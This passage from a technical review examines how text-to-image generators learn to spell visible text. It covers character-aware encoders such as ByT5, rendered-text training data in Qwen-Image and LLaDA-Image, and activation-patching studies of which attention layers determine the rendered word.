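The OCR software probably understated the gain. Liu and colleagues checked 128 images by hand, half from the generator with T5-XXL and half from the one with ByT5-XXL. Every image the software had marked as correct was correct. Of the 32 images from each generator that it had marked as wrong, 11 from ByT5-XXL were right, compared with 3 from T5-XXL. If the ByT5-XXL rate also applied to a character-aware generator with a measured score of 83 per cent, its true accuracy would be about 89 per cent. This is only a rough estimate because the sample is small.

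The test included rare words such as "barratrously", which few training images can have contained. A character-aware generator that spells such words correctly is probably assembling them from letters, so deleting offensive words from the training data does little to stop it from writing them.

### Errors that come from guessing

The misspellings indicate what information the diffusion network was missing. Some types of error occurred only with T5 encoders. One generator turned "inquisitiveness" into "inquisiones", keeping the beginning and adding a plausible ending. Others wrote "accomidate" for "accommodate" and "Torondo" for "Toronto", which sound almost like the correct words.

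The clearest example involves irregular verbs. Liu and colleagues asked for 23 past-tense forms such as "fought", "knew" and "chose". The T5 generators wrongly added the regular ending, as in "fighted", in 11 per cent of the images, while the character-aware generators never did. "Fighted" has the right meaning and follows the regular past-tense rule, but it looks much less like "fought" than an ordinary drawing error would. The T5 vectors apparently conveyed the verb and its tense but not the spelling.

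Other errors occurred with every encoder. Generators dropped a letter ("stoping"), repeated one ("posssible"), merged two letters or drew a shape that was not a letter. Since ByT5 provides reliable spelling, Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the diffusion network, which has to shape and position the letters.

Generating several images of the same word helps to separate the two causes. The four images of a word start from different noise, but the encoder's output is identical each time. An error in only one image therefore probably arose during drawing, whereas an error in all four suggests that the encoder's output lacked the spelling information. The T5 generators got at least 10 per cent of the most common words wrong in all four images, including "refers", "similarly" and "stomach". If every common word had the same two-in-three chance of being right in each image, only about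 one in 81 would be wrong in all four. The ByT5 generators got none of the most common words wrong in all four images.

The generator with T5-XXL produced more than 100 images for the prompt 'The word "exquisite" written in modern calligraphy', and none had the correct spelling. Generating many images and picking the best, a common remedy for bad text, would not have helped here.

### The cost in prompt following

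The pure ByT5 generators spelled better but followed prompts less well. On DrawBench, 25 raters compared sets of eight images for 200 prompts, only 21 of which concerned visual text. They judged image quality to be similar, but thought T5-XXL's images matched the prompt better than the ByT5 generators' images on 60 per cent of the prompts. The ByT5 generators were better at text and at counting objects but worse in most other categories, especially colour, where they might draw a yellow banana when asked for a red one.

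Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. They used a fixed guidance weight, a setting that controls how strongly a generator follows its prompt, and a higher value might have suited ByT5 better. ByT5 was also trained on text in more than 100 languages, only 6 per cent of it English. Because a T5 token corresponds to about four bytes, ByT5 processed roughly one-seventieth as much English as T5.

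The hybrid encoder largely removed this drawback. Raters showed no clear preference between it and T5-XXL on DrawBench, and the hybrid kept the large improvement in spelling.

The hybrid also did better than T5-XXL on the second part of DrawText, 175 prompts that the team wrote with a graphic designer. Raters preferred the hybrid for image quality, prompt following and accurate text. The prompts include a Scrabble board, a message in skywriting and a sign asking visitors to refrain from arguing with the chimpanzees. More than half ask for three or more words. Every model still had difficulty with long phrases, and generators with either type of encoder dropped or repeated whole words on the chimpanzee sign.

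### Other differences between T5 and ByT5

The image experiment kept the data and the number of steps the same, but T5 and ByT5 differ in more than their access to letters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use existing encoders because training new ones would have been too expensive. The most obvious confounding factor is ByT5's multilingual training, but it probably did not cause the gain, since they expected it to make English performance worse if anything.

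The text-only test supports this. The character-blind model mT5 was also trained on more than 100 languages, and its largest version spelled 71 per cent of English words correctly, compared with 99 per cent for ByT5-XXL. The hybrid also supports this, because it keeps T5-XXL with all its English training and adds only a small encoder that receives letters.

It is less clear whether a generator needs an encoder that can spell or one that supplies letters separately. For "stomach", a T5 encoder that treats the word as one token gives the diffusion network a single vector, while ByT5 gives it seven. The network can then attend to each letter separately as it forms the matching part of the image. Even if a single vector encoded the spelling perfectly, the network would have to learn how to extract the letters from it. Training a generator with an encoder that spells as well as the largest PaLM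 model would help to separate the two possibilities, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

The experiment was also limited in scale, since the generators worked at 64 by 64 pixels without the additional networks that usually enlarge the images. Every text encoder was frozen, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that train the encoder together with the image generator.

A model with spelling information still needs to learn from pictures of writing. The team translated a prompt for a sign with the word "dog" into 11 languages. The generator with ByT5-XXL drew signs for all of them, but it couldn't write the word in Greek, Russian, Chinese or any other language with a non-Latin script. About 95 per cent of the captions in LAION-400M are in English, so the generator had probably seen too few examples of those characters. Even for Latin script, an encoder can supply the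 order of the letters, but the diffusion network still has to learn their shapes from images.

### Learning to spell from captioned images

A generator with a character-blind encoder can also learn to draw particular words from captioned images, but Liu and colleagues expected this to be inefficient because the generator would need examples of every token. Learning to draw "open" doesn't teach the network to draw "opera" if that is a different token. With a character-aware encoder, both words provide practice with the letters o, p and e.

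The results support the claim about efficiency. Imagen-AR had the same encoder as the T5-XXL generator but much more training. It wrote common words better than that generator, but not as well as the character-aware ones. This doesn't establish an upper limit for character-blind models. An encoder's vocabulary has a finite number of tokens, so enough suitable images could cover the common ones many times. Rare words would benefit less, even though many consist of familiar pieces, because the network also has to learn how to join those pieces.

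Later work has sometimes confused this route with the "spelling miracle". In their 2024 safety study, Liu, Lai and colleagues use that term for the "robust visual text spelling ability", at around 60 per cent accuracy, that they report in image models with character-blind encoders such as T5. They attribute it to training on image-caption pairs that contain visual text. The term originally described language models that learn to spell from web text, without images, and exceed 99 per cent accuracy in English. The 2022 paper gives T5-XXL as an example of an encoder that lacks this ability. The paper may have encouraged the confusion by once calling T5's spelling "miraculous", in a comment on errors that sound like the right word.

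The difference matters when choosing training data, because removing captioned pictures of a slur can weaken the generator's ability to spell it only if the generator learned the spelling from such pictures.

### Removing or shrinking T5 in newer models

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX render text far better than 2022 models, yet they still use the T5-XXL text encoder. Two experiments changed the encoder without changing the trained diffusion network.

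*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of Stable Diffusion 3. The model has three text encoders, T5-XXL and two versions of CLIP. During training, the team independently set each encoder's output to zero with a probability of about 46 per cent, so all three were missing in about a tenth of the steps (0.464³ ≈ 0.10). The model learned to work with any combination of encoders, which lets users leave out T5-XXL to save memory.

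To measure what T5-XXL contributes, Esser and colleagues replaced its vectors with zeros and compared the resulting images with images from the full model. Human raters chose the better image in each pair. A win rate of 50 per cent means leaving out T5-XXL made no difference.

| What raters judged | Win rate without T5-XXL |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | 50% |
| Prompt following | 46% |
| Accuracy of the text | 38% |

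T5-XXL thus helps more with writing than with anything else the raters judged, and Esser and colleagues saw the clearest benefit with longer text and very detailed prompts. But the version without it still won 38 per cent of the text comparisons. A win rate measures only how often a version's image was judged better, not how many words it misspelled.

This test also doesn't compare character-blind with character-aware encoders, because T5-XXL and both versions of CLIP receive tokens. The benefit of T5-XXL could come from better spelling information, a better understanding of long prompts, or both. Esser and colleagues didn't train a new model without T5-XXL, so the result shows how much the finished model relies on it, but not how well a model could learn to write with CLIP alone.

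Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replaced T5-XXL in FLUX.1-dev with smaller T5 encoders. To train each one, they ran FLUX twice on the same noisy image, once with T5-XXL's vectors and once with the small encoder's, and adjusted the small encoder to reduce the squared difference between the two predictions. They left the diffusion network unchanged. They then tested each encoder on 1,000 prompts for signs and similar objects, with wording from a list of 5,000 common words and 500 short sentences.

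The next table compares their results with the WikiSpell scores for encoders of the same size.

| Encoder | Word accuracy in FLUX images | Commonest words in WikiSpell, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 12.0% | – |
| T5-Base | 42.4% | 14% |
| T5-Large | 43.8% | 12% |
| T5-XL | 57.7% | 50% |
| T5-XXL | 59.3% | 66% |

The model's writing suffered much more than its general image quality. With T5-Base, word accuracy fell by more than a quarter, while FID, a standard measure of image quality that compares generated images with real ones, worsened by only 9 per cent.

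In both columns, Base and Large score about the same, and XL scores clearly higher. The smaller encoders' lower scores may reflect imperfect imitation of T5-XXL rather than a lack of spelling information, because Wang and colleagues trained them to produce vectors that FLUX already responds to. An encoder can do this for "coffee" without any information about its letters, provided that FLUX has learned to draw the word from T5-XXL's vector for it. The test prompts also use the same word list as the training prompts, so the scores provide little evidence about unfamiliar words.

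Their comparison with other generators is more informative about the encoder's role. PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev all use T5-XXL, but they wrote 1.3, 21.8 and 59.3 per cent of the words correctly on this test, so the encoder alone can't account for the range. The generators differ in their diffusion networks, training images, captions and autoencoders, and the comparison doesn't identify which of these made the difference.

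In the 2022 experiment, access to letters made a large difference after modest training on web captions. But these results show that a system with a character-blind encoder can still spell well if its other parts compensate, as they evidently can for common words.

Developers still use character-level input. *Glyph-ByT5* (2024) presents a text encoder customised for visual text. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Meituan, describes a generator whose encoder normally processes the prompt as tokens but splits any words in quotation marks into single characters. This is similar in purpose to the 2022 hybrid, since the description keeps its efficient tokens and only the requested wording becomes a longer sequence. A user who leaves out the quotation marks would not get the benefit of character-level input.

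The developers say the method reduces the "memorization burden", particularly for Chinese. A Chinese character is a complex shape, and its code contains no information about its strokes, so the network must still learn how to draw each one. But splitting a phrase into characters lets the network learn each character once and reuse it in any phrase. The report's account of the method doesn't include a separate measurement of this gain. Meituan also trained the model on large numbers of artificial images of text and rewarded it for words that OCR software could read, so it is unclear how much character-level input contributed to the model's final accuracy.

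## Training experiments on the data: transcribed captions and rendered text

Between a quarter and two fifths of LAION's web captions match the words in their images, but only because web authors happened to quote them. Developers of newer generators instead use models to transcribe the visible words, render known words onto images, and train on short texts before long ones.

### Captions that transcribe the picture

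Alibaba's Qwen team asked for the visible words in its captioning instructions for Qwen-Image, a generator it released in 2025, unlike the instructions for Re-LAION-Caption 19M. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, a captioning model had to identify the text in each image, leave it untranslated and put it in quotation marks. The quotation marks separate the visible words from the description, which the flute caption did not do.

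The team also kept some web captions, so one part of the data has web captions, another has model-written captions, and a third combines the two. Web captions often name a plant or cartoon character that the captioning model doesn't recognise, and they prepare the generator for short prompts. The team doesn't give the proportions of the three parts or compare generators trained with and without transcriptions.

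A model trained on wrong transcriptions learns wrong spellings. The Qwen team removed images with very dense or very small print, partly because such text is hard to transcribe accurately. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further check, used for an open model. Two models caption the images, transcribing visible text in its original language and spelling. One of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then compares each caption with its image and rejects captions with transcription errors. Because it also writes some of the captions, it may accept its own misreadings.

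The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes special captioning instructions for slides, comics, posters and teaching materials. The resulting captions focus on wording and layout. Flowcharts and diagrams get structured captions that list the elements and how they relate.

Better captions don't guarantee good spelling. OpenAI presented them as a central improvement in DALL·E 3, its 2023 model. But *Glyph-ByT5* tested the model on graphic designs and found that it got only 23 per cent of the words right in texts of up to 20 characters and 16 per cent in texts of more than 100. The test favours the paper's own system, which was built for such designs.

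### Text printed by the developer

Developers can avoid transcription errors by rendering the text themselves. A program chooses a string, draws it on an image and copies the same string into the caption.

Glyph-ByT5 was an early demonstration of how much this can help. It is a version of the character-aware encoder ByT5, trained to match strings with pictures of their glyphs (the drawn shapes of characters). Its developers collected layouts from graphic designs on the web and replaced the words with random text in about 305 fonts and 100 colours. This produced about a million images of text on a black background.

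To train the encoder, they used a frozen vision network to turn each printed text box i into a vector x_i, while ByT5 turned the corresponding string into a vector y_i. Training minimised this loss:

L = −(1/2N) · Σ_i [ log( e^(t·x_i·y_i) / Σ_k e^(t·x_k·y_i) ) + log( e^(t·x_i·y_i) / Σ_k e^(t·x_i·y_k) ) ]

N is the number of text boxes processed together, and t is a scaling factor that the model learns. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right picture for a string, and the second is the probability of picking the right string for a picture. The loss falls as both probabilities rise.

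An encoder could do well on this task by telling "Happy" from "Graduation" without using every letter. The developers therefore added a second loss in which the wrong answers are altered copies of the right one, such as "Hdppy" for "Happy". In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, these altered copies raised the share of correct words in texts over 100 characters long from 65 to 73 per cent.

They then connected the encoder to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), whose text encoders are two versions of CLIP. Image positions inside a text box attend only to the vectors from Glyph-ByT5, and all other positions attend only to those from CLIP. The user or a language model has to specify the boxes in advance. For this stage, the developers used graphic designs from the web whose source data included the exact wording.

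The next table shows the percentage of correct words on their benchmark of 1,000 design prompts. All rows use 500,000 training pairs except the last, which uses a million.

| Encoder added to SDXL | Receives letters | Up to 20 characters | Over 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 21.7 | 19.2 |
| T5-Large | No | 48.5 | 26.1 |
| ByT5-Small | Yes | 60.5 | 42.1 |
| Glyph-ByT5-Small | Yes | 92.6 | 83.2 |
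| Glyph-ByT5-Small, 1 million pairs | Yes | 93.9 | 89.2 |

The paper's headline claim, an increase from under 20 to nearly 90 per cent, is for long texts. Some of the increase comes from access to letters, since ByT5-Small beats the larger T5-Large by 12 points on short texts and 16 on long ones. Glyph-ByT5, which was also trained to match strings with pictures, scores a further 32 and 41 points higher. The matching may not explain all of that gain, because Glyph-ByT5 also trained on a large set of printed text that the ordinary ByT5 encoder had not seen.

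When the developers increased the number of pairs from 100,000 to a million, the share of wrong words in long texts fell from 25 to 10 per cent. They enlarged the encoder's and the generator's training sets together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. With 100,000 pairs, increasing the encoder's size from 292 million to 963 million parameters raised the share of correct words in long texts only from 73.3 to 73.7 per cent.

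After training on graphic designs, the generator had difficulty placing text coherently in realistic scenes and lost some of SDXL's general ability. The developers addressed both problems with a short additional round of training on a mix of 12,000 designs, photographs of text and pictures generated by SDXL.

### Three kinds of rendered text in Qwen-Image

Rendered text makes up about 5 per cent of Qwen-Image's training data. Natural and everyday scenes account for about 55 per cent, design for 27 and people for 13. The team collected "billions" of image-text pairs. If that means at least two billion, there are at least 100 million rendered images, about a hundred times the size of the Glyph-ByT5 set. The design category adds many posters, slides and user interfaces, but it also includes paintings and sculptures, so we can't tell from its share how many images contain text.

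The simplest rendered images show paragraphs from large text collections on a plain background. A program adjusts the font size and spacing to fit the available area. If the font lacks any character in a paragraph, the team discards the whole paragraph.

For other images, the program prints words on a surface such as paper or a wooden board and places that surface in a background picture. A captioning model then describes the result, including how the text relates to its surroundings. The developer knows the printed string, but the caption matches it exactly only if the model copies it correctly or the program inserts it into the caption. The team doesn't say whether it checks this.

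To make training examples with complex layouts, a program replaces the placeholder text in slides and user interface mock-ups. These examples teach the generator to follow instructions about position, font and colour across several lines.

None of this material comes from other image generators, whose output the Qwen team excluded because it often contains distorted text and other faults. Chen and colleagues use "synthetic images" in LLaDA-Image mainly to teach text rendering, but they don't specify how they made the images. The two models' "synthetic" shares may therefore cover different kinds of images.

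Rendering also gives developers unusually precise control over wording, because they have every printed string in a file. They could remove slurs from that file before rendering any images. The Qwen team filters its initial image collection for sexual, violent and other offensive material, but the quality check it describes for rendered paragraphs is for missing characters.

### From single words to paragraphs

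Qwen-Image trained first on images without text, then on simple text and finally on whole paragraphs. The developers wanted the model to learn general image generation before learning to write. They added images of rendered text in the fourth of seven data stages and later gave extra weight to rare words and characters.

Some such order is unavoidable because paragraphs that are useful late in training would be illegible at the small image sizes used at the start. Qwen-Image begins training at 256 by 256 pixels. With 8-fold compression, each character in a 40-character line spanning the image would be less than one grid cell wide, compared with about four cells at the final size of 1,328 pixels.

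Other developers follow similar sequences. After its main training set, Glyph-ByT5 uses 100,000 images of paragraphs, some with up to 400 characters in one text box, and reports a marked improvement on small and long text. Qwen-Image-2.0 receives synthetic data when training moves from 256 to 512 pixels, and accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens. The LLaDA-Image recipe increases the share of text-heavy images in a late refinement stage at about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

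These recipes change the order of the training images, the image size and the data at the same time. To measure the effect of the order, a developer would have to train a second model on the same images in random order. None of the three teams reports such a comparison.

Qwen-Image-2.0 includes a prompt enhancer, a separate language model that expands short requests into detailed instructions. To train it, the team rewrote detailed captions as short, casual requests and taught the model to turn the requests back into the captions. One example asks for a painting with the complete text of the classical Chinese poem "Yellow Crane Tower" but gives only the title. The enhancer can supply the missing lines, so a filter applied only to the original prompt would not check them.

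### Chinese characters and the effect of exposure

Chinese shows more clearly than English how many examples a model needs of each character. English words share 26 letters, while a model that writes Chinese has to draw thousands of characters. Many of these are so rare that ordinary photographs contain almost no examples of them, which is the main reason the Qwen team gives for training on rendered text.

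The team tested Qwen-Image on the 8,105 characters in an official Chinese list, which has three tiers running from the most common characters to rare ones. Asked for one character per image, the model correctly drew 97.3 per cent of the 3,500 characters in the first tier, 40.5 per cent of the 3,000 in the second and 6.5 per cent of the 1,605 in the third. Accuracy also fell from tier to tier for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, which started at 68 and 53 per cent.

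This pattern suggests that the model learns many characters individually, from examples. Rare characters may also score lower because they can have more strokes and because OCR software may read them less reliably. But a 91-point gap between the first and third tiers would be surprising if the model could assemble unfamiliar characters from their components.

The rendering method may also give the model too few examples of rare characters. Ordinary text contains few of them, and the rule about missing characters probably removes many of the paragraphs that include them, because fonts are more likely to lack rare characters than common ones. Rendering every character equally often would directly test whether the model needs more examples of the rare ones.

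### An open recipe with few captions

LLaDA-Image is useful for comparison because its developers released the weights, training code and a detailed recipe. Its image network has 6 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion for Qwen-Image.

Most of the image network's training uses no captions. A frozen vision-language model, which processes both images and text, encodes the training image. The program hides some of the encoded patches and passes the rest as the condition to the image network, which has to remove noise from the picture using this incomplete description. Later, captions encoded by the same frozen model replace the image patches.

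Chen and colleagues count about 220 million training samples, more than 90 per cent of them without captions, so the generator trained on fewer than 22 million captioned samples. About 2 per cent of the total, or 4.4 million samples, were synthetic.

On a benchmark with two to five separate pieces of English text per image, LLaDA-Image gets 87.5 per cent of the words right, compared with 82.9 per cent for Qwen-Image. It scores slightly lower than Qwen-Image on long texts, with 0.923 against 0.943 in English and 0.913 against 0.946 in Chinese. Its developers acknowledge that the writing becomes less reliable with longer text, more complex layouts or more pieces of text.

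The image-only stage may help more with letter shapes than with spelling. The vision-language model can encode what a sign says, so the generator could learn to draw letters from that information before it sees a caption. But the developers didn't test this. They claim that using mostly real images slows early progress but eventually produces more realistic pictures. They give no figures for this and make no separate claim about text.

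### Accurate spelling without letters in the encoder

Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, as its text encoder and keeps it frozen. The encoder receives tokens, and the design has no separate input for letters, so the encoder is probably character-blind, although the team doesn't describe how it splits words. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that character-blind models needed more than 100 billion parameters for near-perfect spelling. Qwen-Image's long, mostly correct texts seem to contradict that conclusion.

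Both findings can be true, because the 2022 threshold applies to models that learn from text alone, whereas an image generator also learns from captioned pictures. The findings don't settle how much each of Qwen-Image's training images, encoder and large image network contributes to its spelling.

**Exact text pairs** have the best experimental support. In the Glyph-ByT5 experiments, more pairs reduced errors when the rest of the system stayed the same, but the experiments varied the number of pairs only for a character-aware encoder. The closest evidence for a character-blind encoder is the T5-Large row in the table above. SDXL with this encoder reached 48 per cent on short texts after training on 500,000 designs. The generator DeepFloyd IF uses the much larger T5-XXL encoder and was trained on other data. It reached only 18 per cent on the same benchmark. Suitable images may thus matter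 more than a larger encoder, but the two generators differ in many other ways.

Training on images paired with their exact text may not be enough without an encoder that passes on more information about the requested words than CLIP does. The note to the Glyph-ByT5 table implies that SDXL without an added encoder also trained on the 500,000 designs, and it still got only about a fifth of the words right. But the paper doesn't describe this training run, and the row may show the original SDXL instead.

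For Qwen-Image, the contribution of exact pairs is inferred from how the whole system performs. The model writes rare Chinese characters less well than common ones, which fits this inference well. The number of captioned pairs can't be the only factor, because LLaDA-Image writes about as well as Qwen-Image after fewer than 22 million captioned samples, perhaps a fifth of the number of rendered images in Qwen-Image's data. More accurate captions, the image-only stage or the encoder could each make up for the smaller number.

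Using better language models as encoders may help image models spell, but this is untested. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model spelled common English words better than T5-XXL in the 2022 tests. Qwen2.5-VL is similar in size and much newer, so its vectors may contain more spelling information than T5's. Researchers could check this with the WikiSpell test.

Qwen2.5-VL also has an advantage over PaLM and T5 because it trained on images as well as text. To transcribe a sign, a model has to connect letter shapes with tokens. Glyph-ByT5 gained a lot from matching strings with pictures, so it is reasonable to think that this experience helps. The Qwen team chose the encoder partly because its representations of language and images already correspond, but they didn't train the same generator with a different encoder. Comparing Qwen-Image with Qwen-Image-2.0, which uses Qwen3-VL, wouldn't isolate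 the encoder either, because the newer model also has a new autoencoder, new captions and a prompt enhancer.

**Larger image networks** are neither necessary nor sufficient for writing legible text. LLaDA-Image writes about as well as Qwen-Image with less than a third of the parameters. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter generator whose developers claim similar text quality to Qwen-Image. Size also does little for models that write badly. In the Qwen team's published comparison, SANA-1.5 scores 0.054 out of 1 for English text with 1.6 billion parameters and 0.069 with 4.8 billion. Show-o2 scores 0.002 with both 1.5 and 7 billion, while Qwen-Image scores 0.891. More parameters might help more once a model has suitable training data, but these comparisons don't test that.

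The closest Qwen-Image comes to a controlled experiment is the retraining of part of its autoencoder. The team started with Wan2.1's autoencoder, kept the encoder, which compresses images, and retrained the decoder, which restores them, on documents, slides, posters and synthetic paragraphs. On images with text, the peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 26.8 to 36.6 decibels, so the average squared error fell to about a tenth. On ordinary photographs, the ratio rose only from 31.3 to 33.4 decibels. The larger gain on text suggests that the training images mattered, although the team also specialised the decoder for still images, whereas Wan2.1's handles video too. The retrained decoder makes small letters clearer but can't add missing ones.

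Developers could test how an image generator learned to spell by leaving a few hundred ordinary words out of all captions and rendered text, removing every image in which OCR finds those words, and then prompting the trained model to write them. The result would also indicate how well removing slurs from the training data keeps a model from writing them. Neither the Qwen team nor Chen and colleagues report such a test.

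## Experiments inside trained models: which layers choose the words

To find which part of a finished model uses the requested word, researchers can change the model's internal values while it generates an image and see how the picture changes. Comparing whole generators can't show this. In 2025 Staniszewski and colleagues changed internal values to study visual text, using activation patching, a technique from language model research that replaces some values from one run with those from another.

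### Swapping a word at one layer

To test whether a particular attention layer determines the word in an image, a researcher can run the model on the prompt 'A sign that says "bakery"' and store some of that layer's values at every denoising step. The researcher then runs the model on 'A sign that says "open"' and inserts the stored values at that layer only. If the sign reads "bakery", the layer can change the word by itself. If it still reads "open", the other layers outweigh it.

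The inserted values are the keys and values that the layer computes from the prompt. In the patched run, the attention formula for this layer becomes

softmax(Q_open · K_bakeryᵀ / √d) · V_bakery

The queries still come from the "open" image, the layer's learned matrices stay the same, and every other layer receives the "open" prompt. Some models also compute keys and values from the image, and the team left those unchanged.

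In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, feeding the "bakery" prompt into the chosen layer is enough. Stable Diffusion 3 changes the prompt vectors from layer to layer, so the stored values must come from a full run on the second prompt.

Staniszewski and colleagues tested every layer that receives the prompt, using 200 prompts. Half asked for a simple sign and half for more varied scenes, such as a word written among flowers. They selected the layer that gave the new word the highest score and any layer within a set margin of that score, so the number of selected layers depends partly on the margin. The next table shows the selected layers and the effect of swapping the word there. The scores are the F1 values that ignore letter order.

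| Model | Selected layers | Share of parameters | Old word, before and after | New word, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.61% | 0.354 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 0.21% | 0.554 → 0.260 | 0.244 → 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 0.23% | 0.544 → 0.266 | 0.231 → 0.333 |

The new word scores above 0.2 even before the swap because unrelated words share some letters. A perfect swap would raise the new word's score to the old word's original score. The swap achieved about 80 per cent of that gain in SDXL and 75 per cent in DeepFloyd IF, but only 33 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3.

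In Stable Diffusion 3, the old word's score fell almost to the level of an unrelated word. Changing the prompt at layer 10 therefore removed most of the old word, but was much less effective at producing the new one. The other 23 layers still received the old prompt, which may have interfered.

The result also depends on the prompt. In a separate editing test, the swap at layer 10 in Stable Diffusion 3 gave the new word a score of 0.68 on simple signs and 0.39 in varied scenes. A version of prompt-to-prompt, an older editing method that isn't confined to one layer, scored 0.90 and 0.66, so the model could write the new words considerably better than it did with the swap at layer 10 alone. But prompt-to-prompt also changed more of the picture. On simple signs, its images had a structural similarity of 0.58 to the originals, compared with 0.74 for the swap (1 means identical).

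The evidence that a few layers are enough is clearest for SDXL, where the team varied how many layers received the new prompt.

| Layers given the new prompt | Old word | New word | Similarity to original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55–57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10 layers | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 30 layers | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
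| All 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Giving all 70 layers the new prompt is the same as generating an ordinary image from it, so 0.34 is the most a swap could be expected to achieve. Changing the prompt in only three layers comes close to this and preserves much more of the original picture. Changing it in layer 55 alone weakens the old word but hardly produces the new one, which suggests that the layers work together. A search that tests one layer at a time could miss layers that have an effect only in combination.

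SDXL renders text poorly, however, so only 0.15 points separate an unrelated word from the model's best result. The evidence for a single decisive layer is weaker in Stable Diffusion 3, which renders text much better.

### What the selected layers take from the prompt

The selected layers seem to respond to the requested word and very little else in the prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues also inserted prompts that changed both the word and the setting, for instance from a sign to a book cover. In Stable Diffusion 3, the images still matched the original setting (CLIP score 0.684) better than the new one (0.446). The scores were nearly the same without any change in the prompt, at 0.675 and 0.443.

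The style of the lettering is less localised. The team tried to switch the lettering in Stable Diffusion 3 between handwriting, neon, graffiti and comic styles. Giving layer 10 the new prompt did not change the style. At least 7 of the 24 layers had to receive it, and by then the rest of the picture had changed noticeably too.

The effect of patching also depends on when it starts. Stable Diffusion 3 generated these images in 28 steps. When the team left the first two steps unpatched, the new word's score on simple signs dropped from 0.68 to 0.53, though in varied scenes it rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41. The model may therefore determine part of a simple sign's wording in those first two steps. SDXL showed no such drop when patching began four steps late.

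Two later studies also point to the early steps. *TextGuider* (2025) reports that correctly written text correlates with strong early attention to the quoted words in the part of the image where the text will appear. In failed attempts, this attention is weak or scattered, though that may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced how internal features of FLUX.1 influence one another and found that the prompt drives more of the computation at first and the half-finished image more later. None of the cases it describes in detail involves visual text.

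### Training only the selected layers

If these layers matter for writing, training them should make the model better at it. Staniszewski and colleagues tested this on SDXL with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. They used 74,285 images containing text, each captioned 'An image with text saying "…"', where the quoted words were what OCR software had read in the image.

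One version trained the three selected layers, and the other trained all 70. The 70-layer version improved faster at first, but after about 20 passes through the data, its images became much less varied and stopped matching their prompts. The three-layer version kept improving its text and lost little variety.

Training any three layers might do less damage than training 70, so the team also trained other groups of three neighbouring layers to check whether it had found the right ones. Training these groups produced much worse text than training the selected group, and in some cases worse text than the original SDXL.

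The three-layer version wrote better than the 70-layer version even when it was trained on 20,000 images and the 70-layer version on 200,000. All versions in this test used the same learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. The 70-layer version might have done better with a lower rate.

The published figures come from repeating the word swap with the newly trained layers. The new word's F1 score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on simple signs but only from 0.32 to 0.33 in varied scenes. Average edit distance improved much more, falling from 76 to 26 on signs and from 103 to 38 in scenes.

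An edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer string. Since each prompt asked for a single word, an average distance of 76 means the OCR software read long stretches of unwanted text. Much of the improvement may therefore come from SDXL drawing less unwanted text, with a smaller gain in spelling. The team didn't report this kind of training for DeepFloyd IF or Stable Diffusion 3, so it is unclear whether a model that already writes well would benefit.

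### Where a word enters and where its spelling is stored

Activation patching leaves the weights unchanged, so the selected layer uses the same matrices for "open" and "bakery", and only the prompt vectors passing through them differ. A successful swap therefore shows where information about the requested word reaches the image, but doesn't show that the layer's parameters store the word's spelling or the shapes of its letters.

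In SDXL, the inserted information comes straight from the text encoder. It could describe the letters, or it could only identify the word, with the diffusion network determining the word's appearance. The selected three layers are followed by twelve more that receive the prompt, and the whole network runs again at every denoising step, so letters could form at many later points.

The paper's claim that less than 1 per cent of the parameters influence the text in an image is therefore too strong. The swap shows that the choice of word depends mainly on what a few layers receive from the prompt. The rest of the network still has to draw that word in a suitable place, size and style.

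Stable Diffusion 3 is harder to interpret because of its joint attention. The values stored at layer 10 in the "bakery" run may already include information about the lettering in the "bakery" image, so layer 10 could be passing on some of that information as well as the original request. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) uses a related method on newer image-editing models, moving prompt vectors from one editing run to another to test whether they carry details of a reference picture.

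Blocking the prompt at the selected layers, without inserting another word, would help separate the choice of word from the drawing of letters. If the model then wrote clear but wrong words, the letter shapes would have to be stored elsewhere. If it produced only scribbles, the layers might do more than pass on the requested word.

The distinction matters for safety because a change at these layers could block a requested word but leave the model able to write it. Staniszewski and colleagues used the swap to replace offensive words during generation. Kumar and colleagues, however, concluded from their own tests that the text encoder was a more promising place to intervene.

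### Words that the prompt leaves open

A prompt can also mention a shop sign without specifying its words. The model then has to generate the words itself, and the layers that determine them may not be the ones that transmit a word given in the prompt.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied such open choices in pictures of people. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label the resulting images by gender, age and race. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from a layer's internal values.

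The probes predicted gender better from values recorded after self-attention, where positions in the image exchange information, than from those recorded after cross-attention, where the prompt enters. Zaleska and colleagues also steered the internal values towards particular outcomes and measured how far the resulting mix of genders was from the intended one. The distance was 0.564 before steering, 0.365 with steering after cross-attention and 0.085 with steering after self-attention. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race. When they retrained the layers instead, self-attention was better for gender and cross-attention was better for age and race.

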